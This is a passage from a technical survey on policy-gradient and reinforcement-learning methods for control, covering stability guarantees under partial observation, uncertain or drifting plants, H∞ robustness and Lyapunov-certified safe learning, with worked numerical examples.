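The guarantee holds if the errors in the gradients and costs are small enough, and the number of evaluations needed is polynomial in the size of the problem. This resolves the question of how a policy gradient method can find its first stabilising controller, which Fazel and colleagues had left open.

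Discount annealing doesn't keep the plant stable while it searches for a controller. Discounting changes only how the cost is calculated, so a linear plant still diverges under an early controller. At γ = 0.6 and k = 0, it takes 32 steps to accumulate 99% of the discounted cost, during which the state grows about 340-fold. The method is therefore suited to a simulator, or to a plant that tolerates short unstable trials from tiny start states.

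The simulator is essential for nonlinear plants, because discounting the cost is no longer equivalent to damping the motion. Perdomo and colleagues damp the motion directly by multiplying the simulated next state by √γ at every step, which they acknowledge may be impossible on a physical system. Their guarantee for smooth nonlinear plants covers only start states close to the operating point.

The tests used a simulated cart-pole with four state variables, one input and 20 control steps per second. Each cost estimate was an average over 5,000 simulated trials of 1,000 steps, and each round included 200 gradient updates. In all 20 runs, five at each of four sizes of start state, the method found a stabilising controller in at most nine rounds.

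Perdomo and colleagues then measured the largest ball of start states from which the controller brought the pole upright. Its radius was about 0.703 after training with start states of size 0.1, and between 0.769 and 0.777 after training at size 0.7. For comparison, the radius was 0.703 for the LQR controller for the linearised plant and 0.506 for an H∞ controller. Training on larger motions apparently let the method adapt to the nonlinearity. But when training used start states of size about 0.75, the state diverged in some runs even with damping, leaving no usable gradient.

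The experiment shows that raising γ in stages works on this plant. Because the program computed its gradients by differentiating through the simulator, the experiment doesn't test the harder task of estimating gradients from measured costs alone.

### Measuring only part of the state

Most machines have fewer sensors than state variables, so the controller receives only an output y = Cx, usually with measurement noise. The simplest controller is *static output feedback*, u = −Ky, which multiplies the current measurements by a fixed gain.

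The set of stabilising gains can then fall into separate pieces. Consider the plant

x₁(t+1) = x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = x₃(t), x₃(t+1) = −1.2x₂(t) + u(t),

with one sensor that measures y = x₁ + 4x₃. The loop u = −ky is stable for k between about 0.258 and 0.44, and also between −0.44 and −0.258. Everything between the two intervals is unstable, including k = 0. Sadamoto and Tanaka (2025), in *Policy Gradient Method for LQG Control via Input–Output-History Representation*, describe such sets as typically disconnected.

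A stability region made of separate pieces limits which controllers descent can reach, but doesn't by itself invalidate the stability guarantee. If the start states cover every direction, the cost in this example still rises to infinity at both ends of each interval, so a bounded cost implies stability.

A controller can do better by remembering past measurements. *Linear quadratic Gaussian* control, or LQG, adds Gaussian noise to the plant and the sensors and minimises the average cost per step. The best controller combines a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the state from past inputs and measurements, with the LQR gain applied to the estimate. A general controller of this type has an internal state ξ:

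ξ(t+1) = Gξ(t) + Hy(t), u(t) = Fξ(t).

Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem*, report from earlier work that the stabilising set has at most two pieces for this controller type, and that the two are nearly identical. The more serious problem is that the cost is no longer coercive. Sadamoto and Tanaka give the example of a controller with matrices F, G and H, where H = 0 and G is stable. The controller's internal state receives no measurements and decays to zero, so F can grow without limit while the average cost stays the same.

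The cost can also stay bounded at the edge of the stabilising set. Suppose the plant is stable by itself, F is zero, H is 1 and G is a single number g. As g rises past 1, the controller's memory grows without limit, but the plant's behaviour and the cost don't change because the controller makes no use of that memory. As in the example with two separate plants, the unstable part of the system contributes nothing to the cost.

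Both papers replace the internal state with a list z(t) of recent inputs and measurements. The controller applies a fixed gain to this list, which removes the redundant choices of F, G and H. Sadamoto and Tanaka find that the cost still isn't coercive in general. They restore coercivity by adding artificial noise of variance ε to every entry of the plant's recorded history, much as Liu adds excitation to the start states. Gradient descent on the modified cost then converges to a gain at which the gradient of the original cost is of order ε.

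Sadamoto and Tanaka have no gradient dominance result for their cost, so a gain with a small gradient may still be far from the best one. In their simulations, however, runs from 20 starting gains all converged to the optimal LQG controller. Their analysis assumes a known plant.

Fallah and colleagues recover gradient dominance by allowing fewer controllers. After p steps, the Kalman filter's estimate is

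x̂(t) = S·z(t) + (a remainder that shrinks geometrically with p),

where the matrix S depends on the plant and the noise but not on the controller. For the one-variable plant with noise of variance 1 in both the state and the measurement, the remainder after five steps is 1.1% of the estimate five steps earlier. They consider only gains of the form KS, where K would stabilise the plant if the full state were available. With an unlimited history, choosing K is then an LQR problem in the estimated state.

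The cost again has the form tr(PΣ) plus constants, but Σ is now the covariance of the corrections that the Kalman filter makes at each step. The rank of Σ can't exceed the number of sensors. For a cart-pole with sensors for the cart's position and the pole's angle, the rank is at most two, while the state has four variables. Partial observation therefore causes the same lack of excitation described at the start of this section.

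The convergence result rests on the following assumptions:

- The inputs can drive the plant to any state, the measurements determine the state, and the noise meets the usual conditions for a stable Kalman filter.
- The history is long enough for S to have full row rank and for the remainder not to destabilise the loop.
- The starting controller is stabilising, and under it the filter's corrections eventually excite every direction of the estimated state. Fallah and colleagues propose a version of discount annealing to find such a controller.
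- In the model-free version, the algorithm can obtain the exact long-run cost of any controller it tries. It also knows the projection that keeps its updates in the form KS.

The last assumption limits how "model-free" the method is, because the projection depends on the plant. Under these conditions, and with step sizes that stay above a fixed minimum, the final cost is within a chosen ε of the best cost, apart from an error due to the finite history. A longer history reduces that error, but more updates don't. The history only has to grow with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

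Fallah and colleagues prove that each update has some positive step size that preserves both stability and the excitation condition. They acknowledge that they don't prove these steps stay above a fixed positive size over an unlimited run. This gap matters because, in Liu's collisions, a controller can excite every direction at each moment and still approach the edge of the stability region while the weakest excitation fades to zero. Liu's proof concerns continuous-time LQR, so it doesn't settle whether the LQG updates can fail in the same way.

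## Uncertain and changing plants

A bound on the cost proves stability only for the plant that produced the cost. For example, a second one-variable plant might have the same penalties, but deviations that grow without control by a factor of 2.4 per step instead of 1.2. Gains between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilise the first plant, and gains between 1.4 and 3.4 stabilise the second. The first plant's best gain, 0.794, therefore does not stabilise the second.

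| Gain k | Closed-loop factor, growth 1.2 | Cost, growth 1.2 | Closed-loop factor, growth 2.4 | Cost, growth 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.794 | 0.406 | 1.95 | 1.606 | infinite |
| 1.45 | −0.25 | 3.31 | 0.95 | 31.8 |
| 1.72 | −0.52 | 5.43 | 0.68 | 7.36 |
| 2.054 | −0.854 | 19.2 | 0.346 | 5.93 |

The second plant's best gain, 2.054, also stabilises the first, although at ten times the first plant's lowest possible cost. Any gain between 1.4 and 2.2 stabilises both. If the growth factors of two such plants differ by 2 or more, their intervals of stabilising gains don't overlap, so no single gain stabilises both.

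### When the plant drifts

Wear, temperature or a new payload can change a plant after the controller has been tuned. Suppose the growth factor drifts from 1.2 to 1.35. The stabilising interval moves to 0.35–2.35, and the gain k = 0.317, which had a cost of 5, now gives a closed-loop factor of 1.033, so deviations grow by 3.3% per step although the controller has not changed.

A lower cost level would have kept the loop stable. At c = 2.5, the sublevel set runs from 0.490 to 1.224, entirely inside the new interval. In general, a one-variable loop with cost at most c stays stable under any change in the growth factor smaller than 1 − √(1 − s·q/c). This bound is 0.106 at c = 5 and 0.225 at c = 2.5.

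With several state variables, the tolerance can be small even when the spectral radius is far below 1. The three-variable gain K₁ from the first section has a spectral radius of 0, but if the plant changes so that the second variable feeds the third with a factor of just 0.1, the chain closes into a ring and the state never settles.

The cost still guarantees some tolerance. Suppose the plant changes by ΔA and ΔB, so that the closed-loop matrix changes from F to F + M, with M = ΔA − ΔB·K. Measure the size of a state by √(xᵀPx), where P is the old cost matrix. By the Lyapunov equation, the old loop multiplies this size by at most √(1 − s·q/c) per step. The change M adds at most ‖M‖·√(c/(s·q)), where ‖M‖ is the spectral norm. The new loop is therefore stable if

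‖M‖ < ½ · (s·q/c)^(3/2).

For k = 0.317 this gives 0.045, against a true limit of 0.117. For K₁, with its cost of 609, it gives only 0.00003.

An operator can detect a drift from the running cost, just as they can detect an unstable gain in a trial. For example, from x = 1 with k = 0.317, the penalties on the drifted plant pass 5 at the fifth step. The operator then has to return to a gain that stabilises the new plant, such as 0.794, before learning can resume.

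### Learning on the average cost

*Domain randomisation* prepares a controller for an uncertain plant by training it in simulation on many plants drawn at random from a chosen range. For LQR, the learner minimises the average cost

J_avg(K) = E[J(K; A, B)],

where the expectation is over the random plant. For the two plants above, with equal weights, the best shared gain is 1.72 and the average cost is 6.39.

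If the range contains finitely many plants, a finite average cost, like a finite sum of costs, guarantees that the controller stabilizes all of them. With N equally likely plants and an average cost of at most c, each plant's cost is at most Nc. The resulting bound on each plant's closed-loop spectral radius is weaker than if its own cost were known to be at most c.

When the plants span a continuous range, a finite average cost guarantees stability only for a set of plants with probability one. The most extreme plants can be close to instability without adding much to the average. For example, if the growth factor is spread evenly between 1.1 and 1.3, the average cost at k = 0.301 is 14.7, but the plant at 1.3 has a cost of 546. If the density instead peaks at 1.2 and falls linearly to zero at both ends, the average is only 7.8 at k = 0.3, even though the plant at 1.3 never settles at that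 gain. This average cost is not coercive, because it stays finite at the edge of the set of gains that stabilise every plant.

In practice, a program averages over a finite sample of plants and may miss a rare kind. Suppose one plant in twenty has growth factor 2.4 and the others have 1.2. A sample of eight plants contains none of the rare kind with probability 66%, and a sample of 50 with probability 8%. If the rare kind is missing, the learner would settle on k = 0.794 and destabilise one plant in twenty. This failure would not show up in the sample average, which would be at its minimum.

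The first controller has to stabilise every plant in the range, which is harder than stabilising one. Discount annealing can help here too, because a small enough discount factor gives K = 0 a finite average cost.

### New plants at every update

The program can also draw new plants for every update. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) analyses this method. Each update draws M plants, computes the exact gradient of the cost for each from its A and B, and uses their average to update the gain. The only error comes from which plants are drawn. A kind of plant that makes up one in twenty appears in about a third of batches of eight, so a long run will include it.

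The convergence proof bounds the sampling error the way Fazel and colleagues bound the error from noisy trials. With probability at least 1 − δ, every iterate stabilises every plant in the range, and the final average cost is within ε of the best. The batch size grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Once the average cost is within ε of the best, further updates are not guaranteed to reduce it.

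The theorem assumes that the plants are nearly alike. Nguyen-Le and Matni use this to show that every jointly stabilising gain with an average cost of at most eight times the minimum costs no more than twice its average on any single plant. Likeness thus removes the danger of an extreme plant hiding in the average. But the required degree of likeness is severe: the diameter of the set of plants may be at most

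1 / (50,000 · max(θ, 1) · J⁶),

where θ is the largest norm of the combined matrix [A B] and J is the optimal cost of the plant for which this limit is smallest. Around the one-variable plant with growth factor 1.2, it allows growth factors to differ by about 0.0000002.

The starting gain must meet a similar condition. The gradient there may be at most 1/(256·J_avg³) when B has norm 1 or less, which in the one-variable example means starting within about 0.00007 of the best gain. Nguyen-Le and Matni propose finding the start by discount annealing, but their proof for that procedure bounds the cost and does not show that the gradient condition holds. They call their conditions on the plants very restrictive and say that loosening them is the main task for future work.

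Their experiment goes far beyond these conditions. It uses a linearised cart-pole whose pole length varies between 0.2 and 0.8 m, with 1,000 independent runs of 10,000 updates each. The step size, 0.00000005, and the other settings came from tuning, not from the theorem. Drawing eight new plants for each update gave a lower average cost than fixing eight plants at the start, and the final gains varied much less between runs, but each run took 40.5 seconds instead of 33.1. The paper gives the pole's mass as 1 kg in one place and 0.1 kg in another, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

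### Policy iteration on a fixed sample

For a single plant with a known model, policy iteration needs far fewer updates than gradient descent. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, extend it to a fixed sample of plants:

1. For each plant j, compute the cost matrix P_j and the accumulated state covariance S_j under the present gain K.
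2. Holding these fixed, find the gain K̂ that solves Σ_j (H_j·K̂ − B_jᵀP_jA_j)·S_j = 0, where H_j = R + B_jᵀP_jB_j.
3. Move part of the way, to K + α(K̂ − K).

Plants on which the state takes long to settle have a large S_j, so they carry more weight in the second step.

A full step (α = 1) is always safe with one plant, but not always with two. For plants with growth factors 1.2 and 2.4, a starting value of k = 1.45 leaves the second plant close to instability, and that plant dominates the update. A full step leads to K̂ = 2.308, which destabilises the first plant. Half a step leads to 1.879, which stabilises both and cuts the average cost from 17.6 to 7.3.

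Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie prove that some positive step size α keeps all the sampled plants stable, because the set of gains that stabilise them is open. On a compact sublevel set, the same α works at every update. The average cost also falls if α is at most 2r/L, where r is the smallest eigenvalue of R and L is the smoothness constant. Their proof applies L to the whole step without first showing that the step stays in the sublevel set. An argument that increases α gradually from zero closes this gap, as it did for Gauss–Newton on one plant.

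The initial gain must stabilise every sampled plant, and the proofs assume that the cost is smooth instead of deriving this. Under these assumptions, the gradient tends to zero. Convergence to the best gain also requires assuming gradient dominance, which can fail, as in the two-plant example of Shakeri and colleagues, where the cost has a second minimum. None of the results covers a plant outside the sample.

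The numerical example uses 50 sampled plants, all inverted pendulums whose mass and length vary independently by up to 25%. From one starting point, policy iteration moved almost straight to the best gain. From another, near the edge of the stability region, it first moved inwards and then turned towards the optimum. The paths don't measure policy iteration's speed advantage over gradient descent, because policy iteration used α = 0.1 and gradient descent used a step size of 0.001.

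### A cost limit for every task

A controller can have a low average cost across plants and still perform poorly on one of them. In *Policy Gradient Bounds in Multitask LQR*, Stamouli, Toso and colleagues (2025) therefore limit the cost on each task separately. Tasks may differ in the penalties Q and R as well as in the plant. If g_i is the starting controller's cost gap on task i, the safe set contains the gains whose gap on every task i is at most β_i·g_i, for chosen factors β_i of 1 or more. This set is the intersection of one sublevel set per task, so every gain in it stabilises every plant.

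All tasks share one gain, which follows the average gradient. This can raise the cost of an individual task. For a short enough step η, Stamouli and colleagues show that

J_i(K′) ≤ J_i(K) − (η/4)·‖∇J_i(K)‖² + (3η/4)·‖∇J_i(K) − ∇J_avg(K)‖².

The last term is the harm that the other tasks can do. As task i approaches its limit, gradient dominance makes its own gradient large, and the middle term can outweigh the harm. The iterates stay in the safe set if, throughout that set and for every task,

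D_i² ≤ μ_i·g_i/3,

where D_i is an upper bound on the distance between task i's gradient and the average, and μ_i is the task's gradient-dominance constant. The condition is harder to meet when the start is already good for a task, because g_i is then small.

The plants with growth factors 1.2 and 2.4 are much too different. Starting from k = 1.5, increasing the gain raises the cost on the first plant and decreasing it raises the cost on the second, so with both β_i equal to 1 the safe set contains only the starting gain. The squared gradient difference at that gain is more than 6,000 times the first plant's limit. Starting from k = 0.5 with both β_i equal to 1, plants with growth factors 1.2 and 1.22 pass if we use the exact gradient difference instead of its upper bound, but plants with 1.2 and 1.23 do not.

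The tasks don't need to be this similar for stability alone, because with finitely many tasks and positive definite penalties, exact descent on the average cost keeps every task's cost finite. The similarity condition separately limits each task's loss.

Stamouli and colleagues make D_i less pessimistic than earlier measures by comparing the tasks in closed loop instead of entry by entry through their matrices. For six pendulums with random lengths, masses and penalties, the earlier measure was 2.3 million at convergence and theirs was below 3, while the actual gaps were below 0.15. They report that their measure was on average more than 99.999% smaller than the earlier one for both pendulums and unicycle robots.

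Even so, the new values may not be small enough for the theorem. With the start states and penalties of the pendulum experiment, μ_i is at most 0.001. A D_i of 3 would satisfy the condition only if the starting gap were at least 27,000, and the theorem's limit on the final gap would then be at least 13,500. The paper does not report whether the condition held in either experiment, so the good simulated results support the method but not its guarantee.

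### Pooling data across clusters

Similar machines can share data without sharing a controller. In *Harnessing Data from Clustered LQR Systems*, Kanakeri, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) consider machines that fall into clusters, with each machine's cluster unknown at the start. Machines in the same cluster have identical plants and penalties, while different clusters may have nothing in common.

Pooling machines that differ too much can make one of them unstable. Suppose a machine with growth factor 1.2 holds its best gain, 0.794, while one with growth factor 2.4 holds a gain of 1.45 and has a slope of −590. If both update using the average slope and a step size of 0.005, the second machine's gain rises to 2.93, where it is stable, but the first machine's gain rises to 2.27, which makes it unstable.

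To avoid relying on pooled gradients before the clusters are known, each machine maintains two controllers. The *local* controller learns only from the machine's own trials, and the *global* controller learns from pooled gradients. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It halves a tolerance and improves each local controller until the machine's estimated cost is within a quarter of the tolerance of its optimal cost.
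2. It updates each global controller with gradients averaged over the machines still considered similar.
3. It separates machines whose estimated costs differ by more than half the tolerance.
4. If any group has changed, it restarts the global controllers from the best local controller in each group.

With high probability, each local controller's cost gap stays within ten times the largest starting gap of any machine, or ten times the initial tolerance if that is larger. Kanakeri and colleagues take the set of controllers defined by this bound from Malik and colleagues. Because the cost is discounted, membership in the set proves stability only if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

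The global controllers lack this protection in the early rounds. To estimate a gradient, each machine has to run its global controller with small perturbations. A wrongly pooled update could therefore give a machine an unstable controller to run, and the restart would replace it only at the end of the round. The final guarantee therefore suits simulators or machines that tolerate failed trials better than machines that a single bad update would break.

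Once the machines are clustered correctly, the final cost gap shrinks as 1/√(mT), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of machines in the cluster and T is the number of trials per machine. For the same number of trials per machine, a hundred identical machines reach a tenth of the gap that one would reach alone. Dissimilar machines add no lasting error.

The clusters must differ in their optimal costs, and the number of trials needed to separate them grows as the inverse square of this difference. For undiscounted costs, separating growth factors of 1.2 and 1.25 takes about 1,600 times as many trials as separating 1.2 and 2.4. Growth factors of 1.2 and −1.2 can't be separated because both plants have an optimal cost of 1.95, yet their best gains are 0.794 and −0.794, and no gain stabilises both. Cost alone is therefore an unreliable way to tell which machines belong to the same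 cluster. The paper's main text has no experiments that show how often this matters.

### A limit on worst-case amplification

All these methods assume that each plant stays fixed while its controller runs. A plant that keeps changing can be unstable even if the controller stabilises every version of it. Suppose a plant alternates between two closed loops. In one, the first variable becomes twice the second and the second becomes zero. The other loop swaps the roles of the two variables. Each loop alone brings every state to zero within two steps, but alternating between them can make the state grow fourfold every two steps.

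The H∞ constraint covers such changes. Let a disturbance w push the plant at every step, so that x(t+1) = Fx(t) + Dw(t), and let the output z combine the weighted states and inputs so that ‖z‖² is the usual quadratic penalty. The constraint requires that, starting from rest, the total squared output is at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of h² times the total squared disturbance. According to Hu and colleagues, the loop then tolerates any unmodelled feedback from z to w with amplification below 1/h.

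For the one-variable plant with D = 1, the largest amplification is

√(1 + k²) / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

With h = 5, the allowed gains run from 0.417 to 1.790. Each tolerates changes of less than 0.2 in the growth factor, at any speed, which includes the drift to 1.35. The smallest amplification any gain achieves is 1.56, at k = 1.2, so this constraint can guarantee a tolerance of at most 0.64, which is too small to cover a jump from 1.2 to 2.4.

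*Mixed H2/H∞ control* looks for a gain with low average cost (the H2 part) among those that satisfy the constraint. The usual objective is tr(P·DDᵀ), where P now solves

P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀP̃F, with P̃ = P + PD(h²I − DᵀPD)⁻¹DᵀP.

P̃ is at least as large as P, so this objective is an upper bound on the ordinary cost. In the one-variable example, it approaches the finite value h·√(1 + k²) at the edge of the allowed set.

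| Gain k | Largest amplification | Ordinary cost | Mixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.417 (lower edge) | 5 | 3.04 | 5.42 |
| 0.42 | 4.93 | 3.00 | 4.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.73 | 2.45 | 2.79 |
| 0.82 | 2.09 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| 1.7 | 3.94 | 5.19 | 5.76 |
| 1.790 (upper edge) | 5 | 6.45 | 10.25 |

The mixed cost is therefore not coercive. The sublevel set at 5.76 includes gains arbitrarily close to the lower edge, so it isn't compact, and keeping the cost below 5.76 doesn't guarantee any distance from that edge. The slope also grows without bound near the edge, so no single smoothness constant covers the set. With a step size of 0.005, plain gradient descent moves from k = 0.42 to 0.93. From 0.417, just inside the edge, it moves to about 2.23, which doesn't stabilise the plant.

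### Updates that preserve the limit

Natural gradient and Gauss–Newton steps keep the gain within the H∞ constraint without a barrier or projection. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2021) call this *implicit regularisation* in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*. They use the old gain's matrix P to prove that the new gain satisfies the constraint.

The maximum, over all disturbances w, of the next state's xᵀPx minus h²‖w‖² is xᵀFᵀP̃Fx. By the equation for P, the present penalty plus this maximum equals the present xᵀPx. If the system starts at rest, summing over time shows that the total penalty is at most h² times the total squared disturbance.

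Now keep P and P̃ fixed and replace K by K′ on the right-hand side of the equation. Define H = R + BᵀP̃B and E = HK − BᵀP̃A, which are the earlier matrices with P̃ in place of P. The right-hand side changes by

- −4η(1 − η)·EᵀH⁻¹E for the Gauss–Newton step K′ = K − 2ηH⁻¹E;
- −4η·Eᵀ(I − ηH)E for the natural gradient step K′ = K − 2ηE.

The first change cannot raise the penalty in any state direction if η is below 1, and neither can the second if η is below 1/‖H‖. The right-hand side is then at most P, so summing over time as before shows that the new loop's amplification is at most h. Perturbing P slightly makes the bound strict. Without disturbance, xᵀPx also falls at every step because Q is positive definite, so K′ is stabilising.

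The argument isn't circular, because P comes from the old gain, before the update. The new gain's matrix is no larger than P, so the cost doesn't rise and the step limit computed at the first gain remains valid. In the example, Gauss–Newton with η = ½ moves the gain from k = 0.417 to 1.04, where the largest amplification is only 1.7.

This proof does not apply to plain gradient descent, whose update also multiplies E by a covariance matrix. This can raise the right-hand side in some state directions while lowering it in others, in which case P can no longer be used to prove anything about the new loop.

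The proof requires that A, B and D are known exactly and that the first gain already satisfies the constraint. An update computed from a wrong model keeps the modelled plant within the limit, but this guarantee applies to the real plant only if it differs from the model by no more than the tolerance 1/h.

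## Nonlinear systems and neural-network controllers

An H∞ limit lets a linear controller tolerate modelling errors that are small in proportion to the state. A motor's force limit causes an error that is zero near rest but grows with the state, so the stability guarantee holds only for states close enough to rest.

### A stable linear loop with a limited motor

In the one-variable plant with gain k = 0.8, suppose the motor can push with a force of at most 1. For states up to 1.25 in size, the motor delivers the commanded force, and the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.4 each step. Beyond 1.25 the motor pushes with its full force of 1, so a positive state follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1. Under this rule, the state's distance from 5, the limit found earlier for this motor, grows by 20% per step.

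| Step | State, starting from 4.9 | State, starting from 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 4.38 | 5.62 |
| 20 | 1.17 | 8.83 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 14.5 |

The linear loop with factor 0.4 remains stable with any extra term smaller than 0.6 times the state. The extra term here is the force the motor cannot deliver, which is 0.8|x| − 1 once |x| exceeds 1.25. It is smaller than 0.6|x| exactly when |x| is below 5.

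Trials near rest do not reveal this limit. From a start state of 1, the controller never commands more than 0.8, so the measured cost is 1.952, the same as with an unlimited motor. In a linear loop, multiplying a start state by 100 multiplies the whole trajectory by 100, and one trial in each independent direction determines the behaviour from every state. A nonlinear loop does not scale this way, so a finite cost from small start states does not imply a finite cost from large ones.

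### Certifying a region of states

A *Lyapunov function* v assigns each state a number that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step of the closed loop within some region. Its sublevel set at level c contains all states with v(x) ≤ c. If the closed loop is continuous, this set is bounded, and v falls at every state in it except rest, then the set lies inside the region of attraction. A trajectory that starts in the set can't leave, because v would have to rise above c. Along the trajectory, v also can't level off at a positive value, because it falls by at least some fixed amount per step while it is between that value and c. The trajectory therefore returns to rest.

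For the limited motor, v(x) = x² decreases at every nonzero state with |x| < 5, so any level below 25 gives a valid certificate.

This sublevel set contains states and is defined for one fixed controller, whereas a cost sublevel set contains controllers. After a policy update, the old function v still certifies the old region if v also decreases along the new controller's trajectories there. A low cost from a few start states doesn't guarantee this decrease, so it has to be checked separately.

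Every state in the sublevel set must pass the test. Suppose the motor can push left with a force of up to 8 but right with only 0.5, and the gain is 2. From x = 4 the next state is −3.2, so v = x² falls from 16 to 10.24. But at −3.2 the motor is too weak to push the state back, so it moves to −3.34 and keeps moving away from zero. The sublevel sets that pass are those inside |x| < 2.5.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) applies this method to an iron ball held in the air by a magnet. The paper's Lyapunov function falls on a set of states larger than any of the function's sublevel sets in the tested domain. The paper takes this as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the certified one. That may be true, but a fall in the function at one state doesn't prove that the trajectory from there returns to rest, as the example of the lopsided motor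 shows.

### When a value function will do

Finding a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear plant is hard in general. Reinforcement learning offers a candidate in the *value function*, the total future cost from each state under the current policy. Without discounting, each step lowers this total by the penalty r(x) for that step:

v(next state) = v(x) − r(x).

If the penalty is positive everywhere except at rest, v falls at every step wherever it is finite. Berkenkamp and colleagues, whose learning method comes next, use this fact, though their paper prints the inequality the wrong way round. For a linear loop, v is the function xᵀPx from the Lyapunov equation. With the limited motor, v(4.9) is about 369, while the linear formula gives 47. As the state approaches 5, v grows without bound, so it again acts as a barrier, this time in the space of states.

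With a discount factor γ, the next value is (v(x) − r(x))/γ instead. It is lower than v(x) only if

r(x) > (1 − γ)·v(x).

For the unlimited plant with k = 0 and γ = 0.6, the penalty is x² and the right-hand side is 2.94x², so the discounted value function rises at every step. At the discounted optimum, k = 0.612, the penalty is 1.37x² and the right-hand side is 0.69x², so the value function falls.

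In continuous time, *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the optimal value function, assuming that Q and R are positive definite and that the function has a sufficiently smooth gradient. With a bounded disturbance entering through the input, the value still falls whenever the state is larger than √(2r̄/q) times the largest disturbance, where r̄ is the largest eigenvalue of R and q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q.

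A learning program usually has only an approximation of the value function. If the approximation is off by at most e at every state, the current penalty must exceed 2e to guarantee that the approximate value falls. With k = 0.8 and e = 0.01, the penalty is too small to guarantee this for states within about 0.11 of rest. Nearly every method below has the same difficulty near rest.

### Learning inside a certified region

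*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Lyapunov function to decide which policy updates to accept and where to collect data. It represents the plant as a known model plus an unknown error, and assumes that the plant, the policy and the Lyapunov function are all *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that their outputs change at a bounded rate as their inputs change.

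1. **Start with a safe policy.** An engineer supplies a policy that returns the plant to rest from some small set of states. A controller designed on the approximate model will often do, since such models tend to be accurate near rest.
2. **Fit a statistical model with error bounds.** Berkenkamp and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the next state and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty shrinks near states and inputs that the algorithm has already measured. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state must lie within the error bound for every state and input, in every round.
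3. **Test for a decrease on a grid.** At each grid state, the program computes the highest value of v that the next state could have, given the error bound. This must be below the present value by a margin of L·τ, where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and L limits how fast the change in v can vary between states. The margin covers the states between grid points.
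4. **Find the largest certified level.** The program raises c for as long as every grid state with v(x) ≤ c passes the test.
5. **Update the policy.** In the idealised method, the program searches for the policy with the largest certified level. That search is intractable, so the practical version minimises the predicted cost plus a penalty for states at which v might not fall enough. It then recomputes the certified level for the new policy. If the level has dropped, the program can go back to the previous policy.
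6. **Collect data inside the region.** Among the state–input pairs whose next state is sure to stay in the certified region, the program picks the one with the most uncertain outcome. The current policy drives the plant to that state, the program tries the input, and the measurement improves the model for the next round.

The limited motor with k = 0.8 shows the drawback of the margins. For simplicity, the example uses v(x) = |x|, which gives L = 3.16. It also assumes that the model's predictions happen to be exact, although its error bounds are not zero.

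| Error bound on the next state | Largest distance to a grid point | Certified states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | up to about 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | up to about 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | up to about 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | up to about 4.9 |

The true limit is 5. Better data and a finer grid both help, but neither can replace the other. In the first row, the test also fails within 0.43 of rest, where v can decrease only slightly. The method takes this region from the initial safe set, which must therefore be large enough to cover it.

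The data rule in step 6 permits inputs that the policy would not choose. With a certified level of 3.7 and an error bound of 0.1, the program may try any force from −1 to 0 at x = 3. It may not push outwards, because the next state might then exceed 3.7.

The main theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over all rounds together, that every certified region lies inside its policy's true region of attraction and that no measurement takes the plant outside that region. It also guarantees that, after finitely many measurements, the method has explored at least as much as a hypothetical learner that starts from the same safe set and is given the next value of v to within a chosen accuracy ε. The bound on the number of measurements grows at least in proportion to the number of state–input pairs that could ever be found safe, and to 1/ε².

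These results require a known bound on how irregular the model error is, full state measurements, and a way to reach the chosen states. The exploration result applies only to the idealised method, but the practical version keeps the safety guarantee if the error bounds are valid.

### The pendulum experiment and the price of a grid

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque, which falls over once it leans too far. The initial model was linear, with too small a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the value function served as the Lyapunov function.

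After 50 measurements, the certified region was clearly larger than at the start and lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy also brought the pendulum upright much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

The experiment did not use the theorem's error bounds, which would have made learning slow. It used fixed bounds of two standard deviations, and Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that these give high confidence for each state separately, not for all states together. On a fine grid of 10,000 states, if each state satisfies its bound with probability 99%, about 100 are expected to violate it. So the pendulum's good record is evidence that the method works in simulation, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

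The grid limits the method to plants with few state variables. Suppose each variable covers a range of 10 and every state must be within 0.05 of a grid point. The theorem measures distance by summing the absolute differences in all variables, so one variable needs 100 grid points, two need 40,000, and four, as in a cart-pole, need about 26 billion. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid that is fine only where the decrease is small. They also point out that the calculation doesn't have to run in real time, because the last certified policy can safely control the plant until it finishes.

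### Plants that are nearly linear

If the nonlinearity is weak enough, the cost itself may keep a useful shape, and a gradient method can work without a grid of states. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Policy gradient converges to the globally optimal policy for nearly linear-quadratic regulators*, study plants of the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + C φ(x(t)) + B u(t), with u = −K₁x − K₂φ(x).

The functions in φ are known, but the matrices A, B and C need not be. The constant ℓ bounds how fast φ can change, and the constant ℓ′ bounds how fast its slope can change.

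The cost can have several local minima, so the starting policy matters. Han and colleagues start with K₁ from the LQR problem that ignores φ, and a K₂ that cancels as much of the nonlinear term as is worthwhile under the same cost matrix P. If A, B and C are unknown, least squares will, with high probability, recover them exactly from enough noiseless transitions.

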